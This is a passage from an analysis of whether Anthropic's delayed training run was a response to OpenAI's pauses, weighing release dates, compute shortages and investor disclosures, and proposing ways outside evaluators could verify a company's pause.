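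Product launches didn't stop either. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's second pause began, and two more models in November. OpenAI's pause didn't make Anthropic hold back a finished product. But companies prepare launches long in advance, so we can't infer much from the dates about what Anthropic's researchers were doing at the time.

The best evidence that Anthropic was responding to OpenAI is that its delay came after OpenAI's pauses. Dearnaley estimates that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about the same amount, so Anthropic would have lost less ground by waiting. But Amodei gives a different reason, and both companies had seen the same incidents, so they might have slowed down independently. OpenAI's two pauses also coincided with a shortage of computing power, which led it to stop accepting new customers for its most expensive ChatGPT subscription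 in September. When companies slow down for the same outside reasons, their pauses are weak evidence of how one would respond to another.

In this example, whether the trade is net negative depends on how much one company's pause slows its rivals, and release dates alone aren't enough to determine this. Evaluators inside two companies could compare how much computing power each company uses for capability research before and after one of them pauses. If the rival's use doesn't fall, the company that paused should count only its direct effect on the frontier.

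They would also need to verify the pause itself. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and one reader of StanislavKrym's post wonders whether the company simply had other training to do first. There is some independent support for the delay. Anthropic told investors in an October document that it had postponed a training run by more than a month, and false statements in such a document carry legal risk. In future, a company could give evaluators its planned start date and computing budget before it announces a pause. They could then confirm that training hadn't begun and that the supposedly idle chips weren't being used for other capability research. To verify the 14-day wait, they would need a record of every job that used the new model.
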